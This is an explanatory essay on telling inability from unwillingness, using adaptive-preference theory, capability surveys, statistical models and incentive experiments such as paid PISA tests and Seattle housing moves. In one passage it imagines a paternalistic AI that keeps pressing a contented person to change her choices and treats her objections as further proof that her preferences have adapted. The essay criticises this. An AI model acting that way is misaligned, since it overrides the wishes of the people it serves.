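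To apply the condition, an AI must know the person's preferences under both feasible sets. If Ben has never been able to climb, he has no earlier preference to compare with his present one. The AI would have to make climbing possible for him and see what he does, and his response could be hard to interpret.

Giving someone a new option can create a want they didn't have before. Suppose Ben gets a lift and, a year later, prefers room B. He may have recovered an old want (which Elster calls release), learned that the room is pleasant, or adapted to a new routine (which Elster calls readaptation). We could use Elster's reversibility test to tell learning from readaptation by taking the lift away again, but that would be cruel.

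New options can also make people less satisfied. Elster discusses a wartime study of American soldiers, which found more frustration about promotion in the services where promotion was more likely. Better prospects may have raised false hopes, or they may have led soldiers to stop telling themselves that rank didn't matter. Elster thinks something similar could have happened in Britain's Industrial Revolution, when people may have become richer and less content, yet unwilling to go back. So if Ben starts complaining about room B's opening hours, his complaints don't show that the lift was a mistake.

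The test is also ambiguous about the past. We could ask what Ben would want if the lift opened tomorrow, or what he would want if he had always been able to go upstairs. By now he has friends and a favorite chair in room A, so the two questions may have different answers, and it isn't obvious which matters more.

Some people instead want things because they can't have them. Elster imagines someone who prefers London while living in Paris and Paris while living in London, and he calls such preferences counteradaptive. If Ben longed for room B only because he couldn't get there, he might use a new lift twice and lose interest. An AI that judged the lift by how often he used it would then count it as a waste, even though the lift had given him the option he lacked.

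### What an honest "I don't want it" is worth

Let *v* again be how much more a person values being in room B than in room A. To allow for adaptation, suppose that *v* depends on how many months *t* the lift has been open:

*v*(*t*) = *v*₀ − *d* × *r*ᵗ

Here *v*₀ is what the value would have been if room B had always been available, *d* is how much adaptation has lowered it, and *r* is the share of the adaptation that remains after each further month. If *v*₀ is 2, *d* is 3 and *r* is 0.9, then *v* is −1 on the day the lift opens, and Ben truthfully says that he doesn't want to go to room B. If the lift takes no effort, he starts using it after four months, when *v* rises above zero. If *d* were 10, he would start after 16. An AI that reviewed the lift's use after three months would find no trips in either case and might give the lift to someone else.

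These numbers are invented, and the formula rests on the optimistic assumption that the adaptation fades by itself. If it faded only when Ben spent time in room B, he would never go there and would stay at −1 indefinitely, even though a few visits would make him want to come back.

Considering changes in small steps might help economists compare situations when preferences adapt. In *Can We Maintain Normative Individualism when Allowing for Preferences to Be Adaptive?*, the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker uses "adaptive" more broadly than Elster, for preferences that past consumption has shaped so that people value what they have above the alternatives. *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013) proves that, under some technical conditions, a series of changes that each seem an improvement at the time can't lead people with such preferences back to where they started. An economist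 can therefore rank situations by whether a person could get from one to the other through such a series, even though their tastes change on the way.

The opposite preference gives no such protection. Elster describes a person who always wants more of whichever good they have less of. They start with half a unit of the first good and one and a half units of the second. They gladly swap this for three quarters of a unit of the first and half a unit of the second, then for a quarter of the first and three quarters of the second, and each further swap leaves them closer to having nothing.

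The theorem suggests that Ben might accept a big change in stages even if he refuses it all at once. He might turn down a weekly meeting upstairs but agree to go up for coffee once, and feel differently about the meeting afterward.

Adaptation also changes what an AI can learn about ability by asking people what they want. Suppose half of visitors can climb the stairs. Of those, 40% have no wish to see room B, and the other 60% go there at least sometimes. The visitors who always take the ramp are then the 50% who can't climb and another 20% who can but aren't interested. So the probability that a visitor who always takes the ramp can't climb is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71.

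The AI asks one of these visitors, who honestly replies, "I don't want to go there." If *a* is the share of people unable to climb who would say the same, the probability of inability becomes

0.5*a* / (0.5*a* + 0.2)

| Share of people unable to climb who don't want room B | Effect of inability on wants | Probability of inability after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Makes room B more attractive | 0.33 |
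| 40% | None | 0.50 |
| 80% | Strong adaptation | 0.67 |
| 100% | Complete adaptation | 0.71 |

The answer lowers the probability from 0.71 to 0.50 if inability has no effect on wants, but leaves it at 0.71 if everyone who can't climb has stopped wanting to see room B. The AI can't tell from the log which case applies. Asking people what they can do avoids part of this problem, but someone who gave up long ago may also be wrong about what they can do.

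### People who are content and not mistaken

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects to using the idea of adapted preferences to dismiss what disabled people say about their own lives. Many disabled people report that they are satisfied and would not choose to be otherwise, and others attribute this to adaptation. Barnes argues that this explanation is circular, because we look for something wrong with a person's contentment only if we already believe their situation is bad. Everyone has adapted to a body and a native language they didn't choose, and we don't usually treat their contentment as a sign that something is wrong.

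The philosopher Donald Bruckner defends adaptive preferences more generally, arguing that many of them are rational and worth pursuing. For example, a violinist who fails to get into an orchestra might come to love teaching. Her options shaped her preference, but it would be strange to call it defective. Bruckner would judge whether an adaptive preference is good or bad by the person's own appraisal of it. By that test, the violinist's love of teaching would count as good, and so would Ben's attachment to room A if he thought about it and approved of it.

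But adaptation can also affect the appraisal. Colburn discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman brought up to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wishes she didn't have such disobedient wants. If we go by her appraisal, we favor what she was brought up to value over the one want that seems to be her own.

Serene Khader keeps the concept but narrows it to preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that formed in bad conditions and that the person would probably give up in better ones. By this standard, Ben's indifference to room B may not qualify if the room contains only a few armchairs, but it might if the room is a clinic. Khader also insists that people with such preferences still think and bargain for themselves, so outsiders should work out with them what to change. A woman who eats last may have decided to do so to keep the peace at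 home. She may not have adapted her preferences at all, since she might eat more tomorrow if nobody punished her for it.

Without such limits, the concept of adaptive preferences can be used to justify paternalism as easily as to expose deprivation. An AI that believed in adaptive preferences could decide that Ana's lack of interest in room B was sour grapes and keep urging her to go upstairs. If she objected, it could treat her objection as more evidence that her preferences had adapted. Pomona College's notes describe even the thrust of Sen and Nussbaum's approach as paternalistic in one sense.

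Probability theory rules out the worst form of this reasoning, in which an AI treats both complaints and contentment as evidence of deprivation, and so reaches its conclusion before observing either. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 0.3 chance that a person lacks an important option, and expects them to be equally likely to complain or to seem content. If a complaint would raise the chance to 0.5, contentment must lower it to 0.1, because the two results have to average 0.3. Contentment can be weak evidence that all is well, or no evidence, but it can be evidence of deprivation only if complaints are evidence against deprivation.

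An AI can offer Ben a lift without deciding whether his contentment is genuine. It needs only good evidence that he can't climb, and he can still choose to stay in room A. Barnes's objection would apply if the AI pressed him to use the lift or treated his staying downstairs as a failure. The choice is harder when the budget covers only one lift and someone in another building, who also can't climb, is asking for it. The AI would have to discount Ben's statement that he doesn't want the lift in order to give it to him, but if it chose the other person, it would have to accept that people who have stopped hoping will usually come last.

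## Surveys and models that measure what people could do

An AI deciding whether Ben needs a lift could ask what he can do as well as what he wants. Social scientists have tried for decades to measure what whole populations could do, largely because Sen argued that a person's capability set matters as well as their functionings. Their methods show how much an AI could learn about ability without testing anyone.

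### Fasting and starving

Sen illustrates the difference by comparing a person who is fasting with a person who is starving. He describes fasting as "choosing to starve when one does have other options", quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011). The two people may be in the same nutritional state, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* notes. They share the functioning of being undernourished, but only the fasting person's capability set includes being well fed. A doctor could weigh both people and test their blood without learning whether either had food at home.

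Sen suggests mentioning the alternatives when describing a functioning. Ana's functioning would then be "going to room A when she could have gone to room B", while Ben's would be "going to room A with no alternative". This states the difference clearly, but somebody still has to find out what the alternatives were.

A capability set contains combinations of functionings, so a list of separate options can overstate a person's freedom. The encyclopedia gives the example of a poor single parent who could take a job with a long commute or could look after her children properly, but couldn't do both. A survey that asked about the job and the childcare separately would record both as capabilities.

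Counting what people own can also mislead. A bicycle gives someone mobility only if they know how to ride, are fit enough, have usable roads, and aren't forbidden by local custom. Sen calls such conditions conversion factors because they determine how far a person can turn a resource into a functioning. The staircase is likewise a resource that Ben can't use.

### Using what people do as a stand-in

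Functionings are almost always easier to observe than capabilities, so many researchers measure functionings and treat them as a guide to capability. Let *a* be the share of people able to do something and *w* the share of those people who choose to do it. Then

share who do it = *a* × *w*

If almost everyone who can do something does it, the share who do it is close to the share who can. Suppose 80% of a population is well nourished, and 98% of those who could be well nourished choose to be. Then about 82% could be well nourished, and people who fast by choice hardly affect the estimate. This method works much better for survival, nutrition and literacy than for visits to room B, because many people who can climb may not want to go there.

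Comparing two groups requires only that *w* be the same in both. *Estimating capabilities with random scale models* (Andreassen and Di Tommaso, 2018) describes a British study in which Ingrid Robeyns found that women had less access to a car or van than men and took part in fewer leisure activities, and that both gaps grew with age. But women scored higher on an index of social relations, based on how often people met friends and talked to neighbors. Women may have had more opportunities to see their friends, or they may have been keener to see them. The gap in leisure activities may also reflect different tastes rather than different opportunities.

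For some people, functionings are the right thing to measure. A baby or a person with advanced dementia can't choose whether to eat well, so a carer should make sure they do.

### Asking people directly

The simplest way to learn about an option someone hasn't used is to ask them about it. If an AI asked, "Could you get up the stairs if you wanted to?", Ana would say yes and Ben would say no.

The economist Paul Anand and his colleagues have designed survey questions that measure what people could do. In *The Measurement of Capabilities*, Anand, Santos and Smith contrast the freedoms people have with the well-being they get from what they do. In a 2009 survey, Anand's team asked about recreation, meeting friends and feeling safe outside by day and by night, mainly to see how capabilities relate to satisfaction with life. A later survey covered Italy, Britain and the United States. On average,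 Italians reported more opportunities to take part in local social events than Britons or Americans, but less ability to walk safely in their neighborhoods at night.

Survey questions differ in how directly they measure capability. "Do you have opportunities to take part in social events?" is about options, while "How often do you meet friends?" is about behavior, so someone who likes to be alone will answer the second question the same way as someone who can't leave the house. Comparisons between countries also assume that people mean the same thing by "opportunity". An Italian who counts any party within an hour's drive may report more opportunities than an American who counts only those within walking distance.

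Health economists use a family of short questionnaires called ICECAP. The adult version has five questions, about feeling settled, having love and friendship, being independent, achieving things and enjoying life. The answers about independence range from being completely able to be independent to being unable to be independent at all. The questions cover abilities that the person may not use, but they are too broad for deciding where to put a lift. Ben might truthfully answer that he can be independent in many things, and an AI would still not know whether he can climb the stairs.

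Andreassen and Di Tommaso point out that direct questions need few statistical assumptions, but that adaptive preferences may distort the answers. People must also know what they can do. The visitor whose leg has healed would say she can't climb, because she couldn't when she last tried. A person who has never used a staircase without a handrail can only guess whether they could.

### "Cannot afford" and "do not want"

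Poverty researchers have much more experience asking people why they go without something. In *Poor Britain*, Mack and Lansley (1985) used a survey called Breadline Britain that listed 35 possessions and activities, 26 of which a majority of respondents considered necessities. Interviewers asked people which items they had and, for each one they lacked, whether they couldn't afford it or didn't want it. The table gives some of the results.

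| Necessity | Lacked it | Could not afford it | Did not want it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week's holiday away from home | 30% | 23% | 7% |
| A hobby or leisure activity | 21% | 9% | 12% |
| Two hot meals a day | 18% | 4% | 14% |
| A warm waterproof coat | 10% | 7% | 3% |

Mack and Lansley counted people as deprived only if they said they couldn't afford an item. In an earlier study, the sociologist Peter Townsend had counted everyone who lacked one. His approach allows for the possibility that people may say they don't want something to rationalize not being able to afford it. If everyone who said "cannot afford" was right, the two approaches give lower and upper limits on the share of people forced to go without. The range is fairly narrow for a holiday (23% to 30%) but wider for two hot meals a day (4% to 18%), where the estimate depends mostly on how many "do not want" answers are true.

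Mack and Lansley tested whether poverty was the real reason for most of the "do not want" answers by checking whether poorer people gave that answer more often. For most items, they found no significant relationship with income. But poorer people were significantly more likely to say they didn't want seven of the items, including new clothes, a holiday and toys for their children. Richer people were more likely to say they didn't want two hot meals a day.

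Rich people can afford all these things, so what they lack shows how much people go without through taste alone. In the richest tenth of households, 4% said they chose to go without three or more of 18 necessities for adults, compared with 14% in the poorest tenth. If tastes didn't vary with income, the extra 10 percentage points would be people whose "choice" came from lack of money. But the figure was 18% in the fourth-poorest tenth and didn't fall steadily as incomes rose, and the researchers had only rough income data. The comparison suggests that some of the choices were forced, but it doesn't give a reliable number.

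Age made a clearer difference. Among people in the poorest 40% of households, 24% of pensioners said they chose to go without three or more necessities, compared with 9% of non-pensioners. Mack and Lansley attribute this partly to lower needs and partly to lower expectations. One pensioner, 79-year-old Ernie, received a cooked meal three days a week and saved half of each for the next day. He said that he had a small appetite and that more meals would cost too much. He was losing weight, and even when he was hungry he didn't eat more, because he needed the rest for later.

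A younger woman, Tricia, had started skipping meals to buy toys for her children. By the time of the interview, she was used to eating once a day and didn't think she could eat more, and she had dizzy spells. Tricia and a rich person who prefers one large dinner would both say they didn't want two hot meals, much as Sen's starving person and fasting person have the same functioning.

McKay's *Poverty or preference* (2004) used two British surveys from 1999 and found that some social groups were more likely than others to say they lacked a necessity by choice. According to Hick's summary of these results in *Poverty, preference or pensioners* (2013), older people gave this answer more often than younger people despite having lower incomes. Halleröd (2006) also reported that people with few resources tend to say they don't want what they lack. McKay objected that, in effect, people have to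 feel poor before researchers will count them as poor.

The answer "cannot afford" is open to doubt too. McKay found that families who said they couldn't afford two or more necessities always had some things that most people considered unnecessary, and often had many. McKay thought they had chosen to spend their money differently. Even in the richest tenth of Mack and Lansley's sample, 7% said they couldn't afford a holiday, compared with 49% in the poorest tenth. The rich respondents may have had a more expensive holiday in mind. As with a painful climb, whether someone "can" have a holiday depends on what they would have to give up and on what counts as a holiday.

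McKay concluded that researchers would get equally reliable results by counting everything people lacked, whatever the reason. Hick tested this with data from the British Household Panel Survey and found that a measure that took account of reasons was more reliable overall. It also agreed better with people's own sense of being deprived and with most of the more objective signs of deprivation. Poor health was an exception, which Hick attributes partly to people in poor health tending to be older. Asking about reasons therefore improves estimates for a population but works least well for people who are old or ill, who are also the most likely to need a lift.

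Similar questions now appear in major British and European surveys, and researchers have used the method in Benin and Brazil. The European Union's survey of income and living conditions lets people say they have an item, can't afford it or lack it for some other reason. The survey is designed to separate poverty from preference, so Ana and Ben would both have to choose "other reason", because neither avoids the stairs for lack of money. Britain's Family Resources Survey has given pensioners a longer list of reasons, which includes poor health, having nobody to go with, finding something too tiring and not wanting it. An AI would do better to copy the British list than the European one.

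### Treating capability as a hidden quantity

Some economists prefer to infer capability from many pieces of information at once. Jaya Krishnakumar proposed a statistical model for this in 2007 and, with Paola Ballon, applied the approach to Bolivia a year later. In a simplified version, *c* is a person's capability, which nobody observes, and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on are functionings that researchers can observe:

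*c* = *βx* + *u*

*y*ₖ = *λ*ₖ*c* + *e*ₖ

In the first equation, capability depends on circumstances *x*, such as income or the distance to a school, and an unexplained part *u*. In the second, each functioning depends on capability, weighted by *λ*ₖ, and its own unexplained part *e*ₖ. If people who read well also tend to have good jobs and good housing, the model represents this as the effect of a shared underlying capability and produces a capability score for each person.

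Such a score can rank people, but Andreassen and Di Tommaso object that only the random terms separate functionings from capability. The equations have no separate term for preferences. Someone who dislikes going out will rarely visit friends, cinemas or sports clubs, and the model will score this person as having little capability to do any of them. This happens because a dislike that affects all three activities produces the same correlations as an inability that does. The model also gives the same score to any two people with the same circumstances and functionings, so it can't separate Ana from Ben unless *x* includes the state of their legs.

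### Estimating who had no choice

Andreassen and Di Tommaso's own method, the random scale model, has separate terms for what people want and what they can do. It builds on the same idea as the economic work on hidden choice sets. A person with capability set *C* chooses functioning *j* with probability

*P*ⱼ(*C*) = exp(*v*ⱼ) / Σ exp(*v*ₖ)

where *v*ⱼ is how much people like her tend to value *j*, and the sum runs over everything in *C*. This makes her Boltzmann-rational. The researchers don't know her capability set, so they give each possible set a probability *r*(*C*). The probability that they will observe her doing *j* is then

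*Q*ⱼ = Σ *P*ⱼ(*C*) *r*(*C*)

where the sum runs over all the possible sets. In words, she does *j* if it is open to her and she prefers it to whatever else is open to her.

The researchers applied the model to a 2006 telephone survey about violence against women in Italy, using a sample of 17,350 women aged 26 to 65 who had a partner. The survey covered eight activities, including driving, shopping, sport, meeting friends and going out in the evening. These allow 256 combinations, so the researchers grouped the women into three levels.

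| Level | Activities | Share of women |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 26.2% |
| 2 | 3 | 19.7% |
| 3 | 4 to 8 | 54.1% |

They assumed that a woman who is free to do many activities is also free to do few. This leaves three possible capability sets: level 1 only, levels 1 and 2, or all three levels.

They separated what a woman wants from what she can do by using exclusion restrictions, which means assuming that some variables affect only one of the two. In their preferred version, her age and education affect only what she wants. Her health, whether she works, her region, and her partner's age, education and violence affect only what she can do.

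They estimated that 24.9% of the women did not have the full capability set. If nobody were restricted, another 16.6% of the sample would do four or more activities. The rest of the restricted women would still do fewer, because some people prefer to do less. Having a partner who hadn't finished high school lowered the probability of having the full set by about 10 percentage points, and living in southern Italy lowered it by about 6.

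Andreassen and Di Tommaso also tried a version in which health and work affect what a woman wants rather than what she can do. As with Ana and Ben, a woman in poor health may be unable to go out or may not feel like it. The two versions fit the data almost equally well, and the researchers say that choosing between them requires information or assumptions from outside the data.

| | Health and work affect ability | Health and work affect wants |
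|---|---|---|
| Restricted to level 1 | 12.7% | 3.8% |
| Restricted to levels 1 and 2 | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| Restricted in total | 24.9% | 23.4% |
| Would move up to level 3 if free | 16.6% | 15.4% |

They describe the results as fairly robust, and the totals are close, but the number of women restricted to level 1 falls from 2,201 in the first version to 662 in the second. All of these women must be among the 4,548 who were observed at level 1, so the share of the least active women who couldn't have done more falls from nearly half to about 15%. An AI that used the model to judge whether a woman who stayed at home had any choice would reach very different conclusions depending on where a researcher had put two variables.

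Exclusion restrictions may also be insufficient to determine the total, as the earlier example of the handrail and the exhibition shows. Suppose that wants and abilities are unrelated, and that these are the shares of visitors who go up:

| | Ordinary day | Exhibition |
|---|---|---|
| No handrail | 20% | 40% |
| Handrail | 32% | 64% |

Perhaps 50% of visitors can climb without the handrail and 80% with it, and 40% want to go up on ordinary days and 80% during the exhibition. Multiplying these figures gives all four numbers in the table. The table would be the same if 62.5% could climb without the handrail and everyone could with it, while 32% wanted to go up on ordinary days and 64% during the exhibition. The data therefore show that the handrail raised the number of visitors able to climb by 60%, but they only narrow the share who could climb without it to between 40% and 62.5%.

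The same ambiguity affects the share of women with full freedom in the three-level model. Andreassen and Di Tommaso get a single figure because they also assume a particular curve linking characteristics such as age to each probability. They acknowledge that estimating anything hidden requires an assumption of this kind. A different curve could give a different figure from the same survey.

The model assumes that restricted women want the same things as free women of the same age and education. If some restricted women have adapted and no longer want to go out, fewer than the predicted 16.6% of the sample would become more active when the restrictions ended, at least at first.

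Women whose partners were physically or sexually violent were slightly more active than others, so the preferred version of the model gives them a lower probability of severe restriction. The overall probability of restriction is lowest, at 6.6%, for a healthy working woman in the north whose partner is slightly younger than she is, finished high school and is violent. It is highest, at 53.7%, for a woman in the south who is in poor health, doesn't work and has an older, less educated and psychologically abusive partner. Andreassen and Di Tommaso warn against concluding that violence gives women freedom, since some men may become violent because their partners are independent. But an AI that applied the estimates mechanically to an individual woman would treat her partner's violence as evidence that she needed less help.

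The survey also had no information about children, income or disability. A mother who stays home because she has no childcare could appear in the results as restricted by her region or partner, or as preferring to stay home.

### A formal model of AI assistance

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, use Sen's ideas to define when an AI system really helps someone. In their model, a person's functionings *b* depend on four things:

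*b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*)

Here *x* stands for the person's resources, *s* for the society and infrastructure around them, and *c* for their own characteristics, such as strong legs or the ability to read. The function *f* is a way of using the resources. The person can choose *x* from a set *X* and *f* from a set *F*, but can't change *s* or *c* at the moment of choice. Their freedom *Q* is everything they could achieve through these choices:

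*Q* = { *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*) for every *f* in *F* and every *x* in *X* }

Ana's *Q* includes being in room B, but Ben's does not, because of his *c* and the building's *s*. An AI could enlarge his *Q* by getting him a stair-climbing wheelchair, which would change *x*, or by arranging physiotherapy, which might change *c*. A lift would change *s*. London and Heidari regard the choice between such remedies as an ethical question.

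This resembles empowerment, but London and Heidari don't consider every new option a meaningful benefit. They define *Q*\* as the part of *Q* in which a person reaches a minimum level of basic capabilities taken from Nussbaum, such as bodily health and friendship. They also define a set of best available lives, *M*, using the person's considered values *v*. A life belongs to *M* if no other available life is at least as good by every one of those values and better by at least one. The person therefore doesn't have to measure friendship and health on a common scale.

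An AI gives meaningful help if it improves *Q*\* or *M*. If room B is a clinic that Ben needs, a lift improves *Q*\*. If his choir rehearses there and singing is part of the life he wants, the lift improves *M*. If the room contains only armchairs he has no use for, the lift improves neither, although it raises his empowerment from 0 bits to 1. Eight new lamps in room A would give him 3 bits of empowerment but would be, at best, what London and Heidari call a weak benefit.

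The two approaches also differ on taking options away. London and Heidari permit an action only if it leaves a person some way to reach the basic minimum and doesn't remove any of their best available lives without leaving something at least as good. If Ana has no use for room B, an AI could close the stairs without breaking either condition, even though her empowerment would fall from 1 bit to 0. Whether this is acceptable depends on how sure the AI is about her values and whether they might change. London and Heidari treat values as fixed and leave changes in them to later work.

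They present the model as a shared vocabulary for ethicists and engineers. They say they don't currently intend anyone to turn it into software that checks an AI's conduct, and they expect serious ethical and technical difficulties if someone tries. An AI would need to know every term to apply the model to Ben, and existing methods supply only parts of each.

| What the AI would need | Where it could come from | What that would miss |
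|---|---|---|
| Resources (*x*) | "Cannot afford" questions | Obstacles other than money |
| Characteristics (*c*) | Census questions about climbing steps, medical examinations | Abilities the person has given up using |
| Society and infrastructure (*s*) | Building plans, surveys of local customs | Pressure at home that nobody reports |
| Ways of using resources (*F*) | Direct questions about what the person could do | Options the person has never tried or thought of |
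| Considered values (*v*) | Interviews | Wants that have shrunk to fit the person's options |

An AI that relied on London and Heidari's model would have to estimate Ben's values as well as his abilities, and could be wrong about both. Misjudging his values is a particular risk. London and Heidari warn that people who act for someone else's good often misjudge what that person values, and that interfering based on such a mistake is unjustified paternalism.

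A random scale model could estimate a probability for each possible *Q*, but only from recorded characteristics. If Ana and Ben had the same age, education, health rating and address, they would get the same estimate. The AI would learn more about Ben from one honest answer about the stairs than from a survey of 17,350 other people.

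## Experiments that raise the reward or remove the obstacle

An AI can change something in the building and see how people respond, rather than rely on what they say about the stairs. It could put a prize in room B, which makes going up more attractive but no easier, or install a lift, which makes going up easier and, ideally, no more attractive. Either way, the AI creates an exclusion restriction itself instead of hoping to find one in old records.

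The table shows how four visitors who always take the ramp might respond, assuming that they all want the prize and that the visitor who has given up on the stairs won't try them again even for a prize.

| Visitor | Prize in room B | Lift | Prize and lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can climb, not interested in room B | Goes up | Stays down | Goes up |
| Cannot climb, would like room B | Stays down | Goes up | Goes up |
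| Cannot climb, not interested in room B | Stays down | Stays down | Goes up |
| Can climb but has given up, would like room B | Stays down | Goes up | Goes up |

The prize shows that Ana can climb. The lift shows which visitors wanted to go up but were held back by the stairs, but it doesn't show whether people who ignore it can climb. Neither experiment distinguishes someone who can't climb from someone who has given up trying.

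### What one refusal is worth

In the earlier calculation, the stairs were worth 3 less to a visitor than the ramp, and 20 trips without them raised the probability that she couldn't climb from 0.50 to 0.73. Suppose the AI now puts a bonus in room B that is worth 6 to her, so the stairs are worth 3 more than the ramp. With the rationality parameter *β* still at 1, someone who can climb takes the stairs with probability

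1 / (1 + *e*⁻³) = 0.95

Such a person refuses only 4.7% of the time, while someone who can't climb always refuses. So after one refusal, the probability of inability is

1 / (1 + 0.047) = 0.95

About 63 ordinary trips without the stairs would provide as much evidence as one refusal. The starting probability still matters. If nine visitors in ten can climb, one refusal raises the probability that a visitor can't climb from 0.10 to 0.70, and a second raises it to 0.98 if she makes a fresh decision each time.

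If she climbs, the AI learns that she can, whatever the bonus was worth to her. A refusal is harder to interpret because it depends on how much she wanted the bonus. The next table starts again from even odds.

| What the bonus is worth to her | Chance that she goes up if she can climb | Probability of inability after one refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 95% | 0.95 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.67 |
| 1 | 12% | 0.53 |
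| 0 | 4.7% | 0.51 |

An AI will rarely know which row applies. If it thinks the bonus is equally likely to be worth 6 or nothing to the person, one refusal puts the probability of inability at 0.67. Five refusals raise it only to 0.72, because someone who doesn't care about the bonus will keep refusing it. The AI therefore still has to know that people want the bonus, even though the experiment was supposed to reveal ability without requiring knowledge of what they want.

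It could check this by leaving the same bonus on the ground floor. If Ben crosses the hall for it but won't go up to room B, he wants it at least a little, and the stairs are probably what stops him. But he might still be able to climb them and think the bonus isn't worth the effort.

Offering a payment can also make people less willing to act. Ana might feel insulted by an offer of money to visit a room, or wonder what is wrong with the room. In *What Motivates Effort?*, DellaVigna and Pope (2017) ran a large experiment comparing 18 versions of a task with different incentives. Money worked largely as expected, and even very low pay did not reduce effort. This is somewhat reassuring about small payments, but people who have signed up for a task may react differently from a resident whose building starts paying her to use the stairs.

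### Paying students just before a test

In *Measuring Success in Education* (2019), Gneezy, List and colleagues used a bonus to find out whether American students score poorly on international tests because they know less mathematics or because they don't try. Students in two American and four Shanghai high schools took a 25-minute test of 25 questions from past rounds of PISA, an international assessment with no consequences for the students who take it. The researchers gave some American students an envelope containing $25 and told them they would lose a dollar for each question they didn't answer correctly. They made some Shanghai students a similar offer in Chinese currency. They announced the money only moments before the test, so it could affect how hard students tried but not how much they had studied.

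According to Gneezy's registration of the trial (2018), 447 American and 656 Shanghai students took part. Without pay, the Americans averaged 10.2 correct answers and the Shanghai students 20.5. Pay did not improve scores in Shanghai. In an earlier working paper, Gneezy and colleagues estimated that pay raised American scores by 1.4 to 1.6 correct answers, or about a seventh of the gap between the two unpaid groups.

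The American students earned the extra points by attempting more questions and answering them more accurately. Unpaid students left many of the later questions blank, although there was no penalty for guessing. Pay raised the share of questions attempted in the second half of the test by about 10 percentage points. It also raised the share of attempted questions answered correctly by about 4 points, so the students weren't just guessing more.

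Weaker students, those with predicted scores below about 11, also attempted more questions when they were paid, but their scores changed little. The working paper suggests that they may not have understood the material. This is better evidence of inability than a refusal would be, because the extra attempts show that the money mattered to them. If Ben went to the stairs for a prize and turned back after two steps, an AI would have much less reason to suspect that he didn't want the prize.

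The lack of response in Shanghai has a different explanation, since those students were already getting most answers right. In a standard economic model, a student chooses the effort *e* that maximizes

(*m* + *p*)*e* − *c*(*e*)

where *m* is how much the student cares about the test without pay, *p* is the pay, and *c* is the cost of effort, which rises faster and faster. If *c*(*e*) is *e*³/3, the best choice of effort is the square root of *m* + *p*. For a student with *m* = 1, pay of 3 doubles effort from 1 to 2. For one with *m* = 16, the same pay raises it only from 4 to 4.36. A group that doesn't respond to a bonus may therefore be trying hard already.

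The Shanghai students may also have cared less about the money. The researchers used the Big Mac Index, which compares the price of a hamburger across countries, to set the bonus at 90 yuan. This roughly equalized what the bonus could buy, but not how much students wanted it. Medvedev, Davenport and colleagues (2024) concluded that the advantage of money over psychological incentives is greater in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic cultures. Someone who used a cash bonus to compare abilities across cultures could therefore mistake a lack of interest in cash for a lack of skill.

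The working paper estimates that the same increase in effort on the real PISA test would have raised American students from 36th to about 19th place in mathematics in 2012. The estimate assumes that two schools can represent the whole country and that scores elsewhere stay the same, though students in other countries might also do better if paid. Sally Sadoff, one of the researchers, told The Hechinger Report that the gaps between countries reflect "some combination of ability and motivation".

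### Helping families find a home

Poor families in the United States often live in neighborhoods where children have little chance of moving up economically, even when the government pays much of their rent. They may like living there, or something may stop them from leaving. *Creating Moves to Opportunity* (Bergman, Chetty and colleagues, 2024) tested these explanations by removing obstacles for some of 712 families in and around Seattle. All the families had a child under 15 and had received housing vouchers, worth $1,540 a month on average.

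The researchers identified "high-opportunity" areas, where children from poor families had gone on to earn relatively high incomes. Each family in the treatment group got about six hours of help from a "navigator", who found apartments in these areas, helped with applications, explained bad credit records to landlords and paid some deposits and fees. Families could still use their vouchers in other areas. In the first phase, 53.2% of families with this help moved to a high-opportunity area, compared with 15.4% of those without it.

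A second phase tested parts of the program separately.

| What families received | Moved to a high-opportunity area |
|---|---|
| Voucher only | 12.5% |
| Information and money for moving | 21.4% |
| Information, money and limited help with the search | 26.3% |
| Full help | 53.3% |

Families got the money only if they moved to a high-opportunity area, so it was partly a bonus, like the prize in room B. It averaged $1,090 per family that moved to one, nearly a month's income. The 8.9-point difference between families with information and money and those with only a voucher could be due to chance. If the researchers had tested only information and money, they might have concluded that most families preferred to stay where they were. The full program suggests that many of them wanted to move but couldn't manage the search.

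An experiment that removes only one of several obstacles can therefore make people look unwilling. If room B had a door too heavy for Ben to open, a lift alone would not get him in, and an AI that saw him ignore the lift would wrongly conclude that he didn't want to go in. Bergman and colleagues say only that money and information weren't enough by themselves, so families may still have needed them.

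Preferences alone probably don't explain the results. If families had been almost indifferent between neighborhoods, so that a little help was enough to move them to better ones, a month's income should have moved many of them too. Afterward, 64.2% of families who had received the full program said they were very satisfied with their neighborhood, compared with 45.5% of families who had not. Three years after the first move, 58.6% of the treatment group lived in high-opportunity areas, compared with 22.4% of the others, whereas families who had moved only because someone talked them into it would probably have moved back.

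However, the program changed what some families wanted. In interviews, 31% of the first-phase families who had moved to a high-opportunity area with help said the program had made them more motivated to move there, partly because it now seemed possible. Many had been rejected before and had begun the program expecting landlords to turn them down. This makes it harder to separate removing an obstacle from raising the reward, and a friendly navigator may have influenced families in other ways too.

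The second phase suggests that motivation wasn't the main cause. Families in all three groups that received something extra mentioned motivation about equally often, in 24% to 32% of interviews, but full help had by far the largest effect on where families moved. The researchers think the motivation came partly from a briefing that all three groups attended. There were only 90 interviews, 19 of them with families who got full help, so we can't rule out that motivation had a smaller effect.

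A lift could likewise make Ben want to go upstairs when he hadn't before, perhaps because he took it as a sign that people there would like to see him. That wouldn't matter much if the AI's only aim was to give him the option, but it would matter if the AI used his response to estimate how many other people already wanted a lift.

### Hiring other people's competitors

Landless men in Indian villages have paid work on less than half of days, and many spend the rest of their time farming a small plot or selling vegetables. They may prefer this to working for someone else, or there may not be enough jobs. *Labor Rationing* (Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani, 2021) describes an experiment that separates voluntary from involuntary unemployment. The paper opens with a remark from 1976 that called doing so "a hopeless endeavor".

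Breza and colleagues hired other people instead of offering jobs to jobless men and counting how many accepted. A job offer at the door spares a man the trouble of looking for work, so he might accept it even though he hadn't wanted work enough to search for it. Ordinary employers also might never have hired him.

In their example, ten workers all want a job at the going wage, but there are only five jobs, so half of them are employed. If an outside employer hires four of the workers, six remain for the five jobs, and 83% of them can be employed. The five who had no jobs wouldn't take the vacancies if they didn't want work, and employers wouldn't hire them at the going wage if they thought them unfit for it.

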